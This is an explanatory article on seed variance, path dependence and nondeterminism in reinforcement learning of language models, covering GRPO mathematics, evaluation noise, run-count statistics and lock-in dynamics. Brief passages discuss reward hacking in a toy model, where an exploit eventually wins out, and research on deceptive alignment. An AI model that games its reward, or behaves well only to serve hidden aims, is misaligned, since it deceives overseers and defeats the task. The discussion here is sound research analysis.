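# Seed variance and path dependence in reinforcement learning runs on language models

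## Repeated training runs, seeds and path dependence

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and scoring can still produce models that behave differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B sixty times, with the same prompts in the same order. One of the resulting models talks like a Party loyalist, and another professes love for the universe. The only planned difference between runs was the wording of the question that asked the model to score its own answer. Thirty runs used each of two wordings, and the results also differed among runs with the same wording.

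A *run* is one complete execution of training, from the starting model to the final model. The *setup* is everything the trainer chooses: the starting model, the prompts, the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Training programs also make many random choices, using a stream of numbers determined by one initial number, the *seed*. Repeating a run with another seed keeps the setup the same but changes the random choices. Researchers also use "three seeds" loosely to mean three repeated runs.

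### How the training loop works

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop step by step. The program draws a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, from a list. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. The finished response is a *rollout*, which for a model that works with tools is a whole sequence of actions. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, the *reward*, which for a mathematics problem is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The program then changes the model's weights slightly to make well-rewarded rollouts more probable. One prompt with its rollout and reward makes an *episode*, and a run contains thousands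 of them. Each of Zhong's runs, small by current standards, took 600 steps of 64 rollouts, or 38,400 episodes.

For the mathematics it helps to view the model as a *policy*, written π: a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, which the weights θ determine. The update follows an estimate of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward, and ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response y more likely. The *advantage* A measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. The update makes responses that beat the baseline more likely and those that fall short less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the baseline. E is the average over all the responses the model might give. The training program can't compute that average, so it estimates it from the few responses the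 model happened to sample.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Zhong used, gets its baseline by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight rollouts in a group are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be larger, about +2.65. If none were correct, all eight rewards would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. If a model solves a problem 5%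 of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer in about two cases out of three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Chance can therefore give one run a strong push towards a solution and an equally capable run none, even on the same prompt at the same step.

Each update also changes the later training data, because the updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. A response that has become more likely appears more often for the grader to reward, while one that never appears can't be rewarded, however good it would have been. Clay and colleagues show this with an artificial task that gives a reward only when the response contains a certain film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned to produce it reliably after some forty steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but when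 the team fine-tuned models to suppress the quotation, those models failed to learn it too. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can get around this problem.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers, lacks this loop. The order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights are still random. But the text of each example doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far, whereas in reinforcement learning each episode depends on the ones before it.

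### Seed variance, path dependence and sensitivity to the setup

*Seed variance* is the spread of outcomes across runs of the same setup. *Path dependence* means that a run's outcome depends on events along the way, such as what the model sampled early, so the final model could have been different if step 10 had gone differently. Sensitivity to the setup is how much the outcome changes when the trainer deliberately alters something, such as the learning rate or the mix of prompts. Repeating a run reveals seed variance, and intervening partway through a run tests path dependence. Measuring sensitivity takes several runs of each setup, since otherwise a lucky seed can be mistaken for an effect of the change.

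Writers use "path dependence" in different senses. Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) applies the term to a whole cluster of properties, including variance across runs and sensitivity to small changes in setup. The post hypothesizes, but does not prove, that these properties are correlated. The narrower sense is more useful for reinforcement learning because one of these properties can occur without the others.

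A toy model from the research group Geodesic illustrates this. The policy has three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. The more probable of the two good actions gets larger updates, so whichever starts ahead tends to take over. If one starts with 90% of the probability that the two share, and each update averages over many samples, practically every run will end with the same action, so there is hardly any seed variance. The outcome is still path dependent, because a trainer who stepped in early and put the other good action ahead would make runs end with that action instead. If the two start even, the outcome depends on chance. Geodesic plotted twenty simulated runs from an even start, and they scattered towards both good actions, less widely when the batches were larger and the learning rate lower.

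In another version of the model, one action is an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task (using one is called reward hacking). Geodesic assumes that honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, while the exploit always earns 1. Runs in which the exploit starts out rare tend to learn honest work first, but some runs with small batches happen to find the exploit in their first few steps and learn it directly. If training stops at that stage, the final models differ a great deal. If it goes on long enough, the honest runs also switch to the exploit, because in this model the highest-reward action always dominates eventually. The same setup can therefore have large seed variance at one step and almost none at a later one, so any figure for seed variance should be reported with the length of training. Geodesic stresses that such simulations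 do not prove that language models behave the same way.

Reinforcement learning tends to make runs similar in whatever it rewards. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) includes three GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differ only in seed. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the three runs solve 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% on a single attempt. Three runs is a small sample, but the spread of about one percentage point is small compared with the differences in Zhong's personas.

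There is no such pull on a trait that doesn't affect reward. Geodesic gives the example of a coding model that could finish its task in a contented or a distressed state. If it finishes equally well in both, the reward is the same, and the state it ends up in depends on the starting probabilities and early sampling. Much of what people care about in a model is of this kind, because they care about its *dispositions*, meaning its tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, most of which never occur in training.

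A trait that the grader ignores can still change predictably across runs if it correlates with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses GRPO to train a policy small enough for exact calculation, and varies how strongly a trait correlates with the rewarded quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A habit of writing long answers, for example, could spread in most runs just because longer answers happened to be correct more often. Only traits with little or no correlation to reward depend on chance events in a particular run.

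### The idea before 2025

In 1989 W. Brian Arthur published an economic model of how early accidents can decide which of two competing technologies takes over a market. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive in random order, some preferring one technology and some the other, and they follow their preferences while the two are close. Once chance has put one technology far enough ahead, the benefits of joining the majority outweigh everyone's preference, and all later buyers choose the leader. The market is then locked in, possibly to the technology that would have served people worse in the long run. *Lock-in* in reinforcement learning means something similar: an early-favoured behaviour has crowded out alternatives that the reward would have supported as well or better. However, Arthur's market can stay with the inferior technology permanently, whereas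 in Geodesic's toy model a lower-reward behaviour keeps its lead only until training has gone on long enough.

In machine learning, seed variance first came up as a nuisance in research on game-playing programs and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a comparison can mislead, but not how often it does. Five runs was a common sample size at the time, and some papers reported only their best few runs.

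Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the causes. They wrote a program for learning the Atari game Breakout, controlled every source of randomness in it, and confirmed that repeated runs produced identical weights. They then let one source at a time vary, such as the initial weights or the exploratory moves, with five runs for each. Varying a single source was enough to change performance substantially. They attribute this to the loop described above, in which a small difference in early experience changes the agent, the changed agent gathers different experience, and the two runs drift apart. Work from this period led to the now standard advice that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

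The effects in these older results should not be assumed to be as large in language models. The agents started from random weights, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning begins, so chance early in training has less effect on the outcome.

Language research of the same years showed that runs can diverge even on fixed data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model of the time, a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples like those in the training data, all hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Some models had learned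 something about syntax, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences shared their words, and both approaches worked almost equally well on the training data. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the two kinds of model also sit in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error in the space of possible weights. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many models that score equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. The term *underspecification* became common after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed the problem in several fields of application.

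Some of the apparent variance between runs comes from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT a thousand times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test questions was only 0.21, so most of the spread came from which questions were in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread reflected real differences between runs. A finite test set could not produce anything like the range from 0% to 66% that McCoy and colleagues observed, but it could explain smaller gaps between runs.

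AI safety researchers took up the question in 2022. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considered how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour during training serves some other aim. Hubinger found too little evidence about how training selects among possible models, so he worked through the argument twice, assuming high path dependence and then low. His later post with Hebbar explained why the difference matters. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training gives considerable information about the final model, and an early correction is likely to last, but two laboratories following nearly the same recipe may get models with different dispositions. If path dependence is low, their models will resemble each other, but late changes in training can undo an early correction or make the results of an early check out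 of date.

Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic and asked for experiments on questions such as whether final models fall into distinct clusters and whether a run that enters one cluster early stays there. Replies to their post were divided. One commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, citing how well results replicate. Another pointed to induction heads, small circuits for continuing a repeated pattern, which appear at about the same point of training across a range of model sizes. Others cited reinforcement learning, where different seeds often gave quite different results, and doubted that a single answer would hold for every kind of training.

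## Where runs come to differ, and how many runs it takes to see it

Two runs of the same setup start from identical model weights but can diverge through five main sources of variation: the initial values of any newly added weights, the order of the prompts, the sampling of tokens, the order in which parallel rollouts finish, and rounding errors in the arithmetic. The seed determines the new weights, the prompt order and, in principle, the token sampling, but not the finishing times or rounding errors.

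### From adapter weights to rounding errors

Many trainers freeze the model's own weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, up to a scaling factor, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. A usually starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. But the first update to B depends on A, so the random numbers in A affect the direction the model first moves in. Runs that train the model's own weights don't have this source of randomness.

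Next, the program shuffles the prompts. Their order matters because a hard problem is wasted at step 5 if the model fails every attempt, while at step 300 the same problem might produce a few correct answers and a large update.

Token sampling uses by far the most random numbers. In the main experiments of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), each step takes 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and a rollout can contain up to 14,336 generated tokens, which allows up to 11 million random draws per step. Trainers can't simply switch this randomness off, because if the model always picked its most probable token, all 16 rollouts for a prompt would be practically the same and GRPO would have nothing to compare.

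Rollouts also take very different amounts of time, especially when the model works with tools. Many training systems therefore run asynchronously, with some machines generating rollouts continuously while others update the model with whatever has finished. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a system in which each update uses 64 completed episodes, so an episode on a slow machine is used in a later update. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that discards rollouts that miss a deadline and keeps a group only if enough of its rollouts finish, so a brief delay on one server can determine whether a group is used. In the same system, rollouts still in progress during an update continue with the new weights, and on average the sampled tokens come from a model five versions old.

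Part of this timing effect is the same in every run. Short rollouts finish first, so the earliest batches would contain too many of them, and the model might learn a false connection between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing this bias by generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, then filling each batch from the full range of lengths. Which rollouts end up in which batch still depends on timing.

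Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds a very large number of terms for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the token's probability very slightly.

### Why a fixed seed often fails to reproduce a run

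*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that when a model generates text, the order of addition changes mainly because the batch size changes. A batch is the set of requests that the server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so the rounding of one request depends on how many others arrive with it. A common earlier explanation was that graphics processors (GPUs) work on many parts of a sum in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits every time.

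Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers, even though the temperature was 0, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable token. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

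During training the model samples at a higher temperature, and the program picks each token by comparing random numbers with the model's probabilities. A tiny shift in probability changes the token only when the choice was very close. This is rare for any one token, but a training step can involve millions of tokens. Once a token differs, the rest of the rollout can differ, then its reward and the update, after which the two runs are training different models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar divergence within long chains of reasoning when the batch size or the number or type of GPUs changes.

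These differences barely affect average scores. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load, always taking the most probable token. The text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone who only wants a score can ignore such changes, but they make it impossible to repeat a training run exactly, because the update uses the text.

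Bitwise-reproducible training, in which two runs produce exactly the same weights, requires more than a fixed seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists the requirements for GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The server needs batch-invariant kernels and must split long prompts at fixed points. Each request needs its own sampling seed, because the standard sampling function's result depends on the batch. The trainer needs deterministic versions of the operations that compute and combine gradients. With these changes, two independent runs gave identical curves. An asynchronous system would also have to fix or record which rollouts went into which update, and a grader with a time limit could still make the runs differ.

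The slowdown from making generation deterministic has shrunk quickly. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34%, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of the two main open-source servers could still be several times slower than their standard modes under heavy traffic. Xin and colleagues' own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token in such serving tests, and it reproduced all 512 test rollouts exactly on each of three models while the surrounding batch varied. The system guarantees this only while the hardware configuration and kernel settings stay the same. Splitting the model across a different number of GPUs changes the sums again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this with kernels that add in the same tree-shaped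 order regardless of the number of GPUs.

Rounding also matters because the software that generates rollouts usually differs from the software that updates the model, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The trainer therefore learns from samples that, strictly speaking, came from another policy. Thinking Machines Lab compared three runs. The one that ignored the mismatch collapsed partway through, while one with a statistical correction and one with exactly matching software both trained smoothly. In another setup, Xin and colleagues saw the reward fall from 0.733 to 0.436 in the standard run and climb to 0.843 in the matched run. With one run per condition, neither experiment shows how often the standard software leads to collapse. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also uses an exactly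 matching rollout engine as its baseline for studying instability.

### Isolating one source

A run that repeats exactly is still only one draw from the possible outcomes, and repeating it gives no information about the others. But once two runs with everything fixed come out identical, a researcher can vary one source of variation and attribute any difference to it, as Nagarajan and colleagues did for the Atari game Breakout. To measure the effect of token sampling, for instance, one would keep the adapter weights, prompt order, schedule and arithmetic fixed and change only the sampling seeds. Exact repetition also allows a researcher to replay a run from a checkpoint with one episode changed, which helps show what that episode caused.

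Published work on language models usually separates only some of the sources of variation between runs. *WinDOM* (2026), which studies small models that locate buttons and other elements on a screen, first evaluated one finished model three times on different GPUs. The model got exactly 278 of 510 items right each time, which ruled out the evaluation as a source of spread. The paper then compared three training runs that started from a byte-identical checkpoint but used different seeds for the optimiser, the data order and the rollouts. The resulting models scored within 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points of one another on three tests. This design separates the effects of training from those of evaluation, but not the effects of prompt order from those of token sampling.

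Runs that start from the same checkpoint also don't show the variance from earlier training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of only the last training stage, starting from one shared checkpoint, and warns that the resulting spread does not cover the full pipeline. Repeating the earlier stages as well might produce a larger spread.

The spreads from separate sources need not add up to the total, either. If almost any small difference is enough to make two runs diverge, varying only the prompt order or only the sampling may produce as much spread as varying everything at once, and each source would appear to explain all of the variance.

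### Spread between models and spread between evaluations

When two trained models get different scores, the models may differ, or the same model might have scored differently on a second try. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a single model's result A on a question x into two parts:

Var[A] = Var_x( E[A | x] ) + E_x( Var[A | x] )

The first part comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others. The second comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Repeated training adds another layer. Suppose a researcher trains R models with the same setup and tests each on the same N questions, with K answers per question. The variance of the overall average is then

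σ²_run / R + σ²_question / N + σ²_run×question / (RN) + σ²_answer / (RNK)

Here σ²_run measures how much the models differ in overall ability, and σ²_run×question measures how much they differ in which questions they are good at. N appears in every term except σ²_run / R, so adding test questions does not reduce that term.

Suppose the true standard deviation between runs is 2 percentage points and the models solve about half the questions. Scoring one answer to each of 500 questions adds about 2.2 points of evaluation noise (√(0.25/500)), so a single run's score has a total standard deviation of about 3.0 points. With 50,000 questions the total falls to about 2.0, and adding more questions can't bring it below 2. Averaging the scores of ten training runs cuts the contribution from differences between runs to about 0.6.

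Sampling more answers per question is still worthwhile when comparing particular models. Across many pairs of models tested on the same questions, Wang found that noise from sampled answers typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions. But averaging a thousand answers from one model gives a precise figure only for that model.

Subtracting the variance due to evaluation noise from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance between runs. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), which concerns pretraining, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds, and the finite test set contributed noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0006. The correction made little difference there because it is applied to the squares of these figures. But for the smaller BERT model in the previous section, it removed most of the apparent spread.

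Evaluation noise can be very large on reasoning benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine finished models twenty times each, changing only the evaluation seed. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the worst variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions. One more correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points. In their later standardised tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten evaluations on AIME, but only 0.3 points over three evaluations on a set of 500 problems. Moving a model to a different computing cluster could shift its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. When they applied this standard to published models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B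 with reinforcement learning, most showed no significant improvement over the original model.

Each model came from one training run, and the twenty seeds affected only how it answered the test. These figures therefore can't show that reinforcement learning itself is unstable, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it is.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured both the spread between training runs and the spread from repeated testing of one model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO five times on 1,023 mathematics problems and listed the problems that each resulting model solved at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, the lists from different runs had an average overlap of 0.751 (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either). Two lists from the same model had an overlap of 0.798. Repeated testing of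 one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between runs (0.202 out of 0.249). Without this control, a researcher would have attributed all of the disagreement to training. Lists based on only 8 to 16 answers per problem overlapped less (0.63 to 0.73), and Chakma and colleagues project that an overlap of 0.90 would require 242 answers per problem.

### How stable benchmark scores are

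The most compute-intensive evidence on training itself comes from Khatri and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with their recipe, ScaleRL. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate as compute increased. The curve's ceiling, around 0.61, varied by about ±0.02 between runs, and they use this as a margin of error when they compare recipes. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than chance differences between runs would explain.

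Several smaller projects have also repeated whole training runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) include repeated GRPO runs, with scores averaged over six benchmarks in the first and five in the second. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) includes repeated runs for programming, and *SD-Search* (2026) includes them for models that answer questions using a search tool.

| Source | Model size | Runs | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
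|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B | 3 | 48.4 | 0.46 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7B | 3 | 58.9 | 0.44 |
| *QLPO* | 3B | 3 | 43.0 | 0.7 |
| *QLPO* | 7B | 3 | 68.7 | 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | 3 | 61.7 | 0.5 |
| *SD-Search* | 3B | 5 | 42.8 | 0.8 |

Three runs give only a very loose estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed value of 0.5 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.26 to 3.1 (a 95% interval). The agreement between independent projects is therefore more convincing than any single row. These are also successful recipes, and authors have little reason to publish repeated runs of one that collapsed. With those reservations, average scores seem stable to within about a point. Scores on small tests vary more. In *SD-Search*, the standard deviation rises to between 2.2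 and 2.8 points on a test with 125 questions.

Runs with similar scores can produce models that behave differently. In the 7B runs from *QLPO*, accuracy varied by less than 1% of its mean, but the average response length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12%. Response length also varied by about 12% in the 3B runs. The reward in plain GRPO depends on whether the answer is correct, and a model can reach a correct answer with longer or shorter reasoning.

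The opposite pattern also occurs, at least in supervised fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained adapters for a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The difference in accuracy between three seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. By the paper's estimate, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time, and at similar length, so stability has to be measured separately for each trait.

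### Rare outcomes and outcomes in clusters

Some questions are about whether a trait appears at all. If a fraction p of all possible runs would develop it, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest fraction that the result leaves plausible, a one-sided 95% bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A trait that appears in none of five runs could still appear in as many as 45% of runs overall.

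| Runs, none with the trait | Trait may still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. Here n is the number of runs, so a million test answers from five models still give n = 5. The runs must also share a setup. Zhong's sixty runs therefore count as two sets of thirty, and a trait that appears in none of the runs in one set could still occur in up to 9.5% of runs with that setup.

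The same calculation applies to traits that appear in every run. If three out of three runs develop a trait, the true share could be as low as 0.05^(1/3), or 37%, so three runs are weak evidence that the trait always appears. A researcher would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens in one run out of a hundred, and that many runs is out of reach for any large model.

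Averages cause a different problem when runs fall into two clusters, because the mean may not describe any run. Suppose four out of ten models use an exploit on 95% of tasks and the other six use it on 5%. The mean is 41%, with a standard error of about 15 points, but no model is near 41%. More runs would shrink the standard error without fixing this. And if an intervention raises a trait in one cluster and lowers it in the other, the mean effect can be close to zero.

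Clusters like this do occur in pretraining. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports tasks on which some seeds succeed and others fail, with few in between. Larger models succeed more often, so the mean over many seeds rises gradually with size. But the most common outcome switches from failure to success once more than about half the seeds succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably see a sudden new ability even though the chance of success had risen gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows up with ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, and links the jumps to when a model learns particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on.

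Listing the result of every run, or giving each cluster's average and share of the runs, is more informative. Even then, a handful of runs can miss the second cluster. In the exploit example, three new runs would all land in the same cluster 28% of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³), and the researcher would report a small standard deviation and a reproducible result.

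## How an early chance success reinforces itself

One extra success at step 3 can give a behaviour a small lead that then grows, because each update changes the later rollouts. Often, though, the luck of thousands of later episodes averages the lead out. A policy with only three behaviours is enough to work out when the lead grows and by how much.

### Two behaviours with the same reward

Suppose each behaviour i has a score θ_i, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

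π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The log of the ratio between two probabilities, log(π_1/π_2), is then simply θ_1 − θ_2. If behaviour i earns reward r_i, the average reward is r̄ = Σ_j π_j r_j. Raising θ_i slightly increases π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the gradient:

∂r̄/∂θ_i = π_i (r_i − r̄) = π_i A_i

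Each score therefore changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage. Two behaviours with the same reward share the same advantage A, so

d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = (π_1 − π_2) A

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. As long as the policy still puts some probability on worse behaviours, A is positive and the likelier of the two pulls ahead. For two equally bad behaviours A is negative, and the commoner one loses more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses GRPO in the limit of very large groups, accordingly finds that correct solutions narrow down to one while wrong ones spread out evenly.

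*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. The proof assumes that the model is a mixture of fixed component policies that don't all earn the same reward, and that training changes only the mixture's softmax weights, following the exact gradient in continuous time. Under these assumptions, Proposition 2.1 shows that the weight of every component with less than the highest reward goes to zero. It also shows that, among components that share the highest reward, the ratio of a likelier component's weight to a less likely one's increases throughout training.

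The proof of the second part uses the reciprocals v_i = exp(−θ_i). For two equally rewarded components, the difference c = v_2 − v_1 stays constant during training while both reciprocals shrink. So the ratio of the weights, v_2/v_1 = 1 + c/v_1, grows as v_1 shrinks.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with everything, but in their model it does. The changes in the scores always sum to zero, because Σ π_i(r_i − r̄) = 0. The scores of the worse components fall without limit, so the score of at least one of the best components must rise without limit. Only the leader's score can do so, because the constant difference c keeps the reciprocal of every other component above zero.

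The takeover is gradual, however. Suppose the first behaviour starts at 6%, the second at 4%, and failure at 90%. The constant difference and the constant sum of scores are enough to calculate the rest of the path:

| Overall success rate | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 |
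| 99% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12.2 |

The second behaviour becomes more common at first, because both behaviours replace failures. It declines only once few failures are left to replace, so anyone who checked this run halfway through would see two working solutions, both becoming more common.

The loop also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under this rule the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded behaviours never changes, so the first behaviour would still be 1.5 times as likely as the second at the end. The growing lead comes from combining the ordinary gradient with softmax scores. Training a language model matches neither case exactly, because behaviours share weights and an update to one can raise or lower the probabilities of others.

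### What sampling adds

With an exact gradient, two behaviours that start even stay even forever. In real training the program estimates the gradient from a group of G rollouts. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the score of behaviour i changes by

Δθ_i = (η/G) × (sum of the advantages of the rollouts that showed behaviour i)

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the three behaviours earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the learning rate is 1, and a group of eight samples happens to contain two of the first behaviour, none of the second and six of the third. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The first behaviour's score rises by 2 × 0.75 / 8 = 0.1875, the second's does not change, and the third's falls by 6 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.1875. If the first two behaviours were equally likely before the update, the first is now e^0.1875,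 or about 1.21, times as likely as the second. If the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.433), as in GRPO, it is about 1.54 times as likely.

With starting probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, a group like this would come up about 7% of the time, and so would the same group with the first two behaviours swapped. After the update, the probabilities are 13.6%, 11.3% and 75.0%. The next group will contain more samples of the first behaviour on average, and the feedback loop described above then applies.

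*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same loop for GRPO and confirms it in a small artificial task with three correct outputs. The policy started with equal probability on each output and collapsed onto an arbitrary one. The paper also argues that a correct solution missing from a group can only lose probability. The worked example contradicts this, since the unsampled second behaviour rose from 10% to 11.3% as the probability of failure fell. The claim fits better later in training. With the first behaviour at 60%, the second at 10% and failure at 30%, a group with six samples of the first behaviour and two failures would lower the second to 9.3%.

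According to *Rate or Fate?*, the size of these random pushes in each step is proportional to η/√G, where η is the learning rate and G is the group size. A lower learning rate needs proportionally more steps to make the same progress, and over more steps the pushes partly cancel. The spread that builds up over a given amount of learning is therefore roughly proportional to √(η/G), so quadrupling the group size or quartering the learning rate halves it. Geodesic's simulations show the same pattern.

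The number of relevant rollouts in a training step depends on the behaviour. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. In that setup, the choice between two ways of solving one particular problem depends on 16 rollouts, while a general habit that can appear in any answer depends on all 768. Chance still matters for rare habits, since a habit that appears in one rollout out of a thousand would be missing from 46% of such steps.

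### Comparison with an urn

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. The proportion of red eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

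Early luck matters in both the urn and the softmax policy gradient, but the leader's expected share increases only under the policy gradient. If red makes up 70% of the balls in the urn, its expected share after the next draw is still exactly 70%, and in the long run neither colour disappears.

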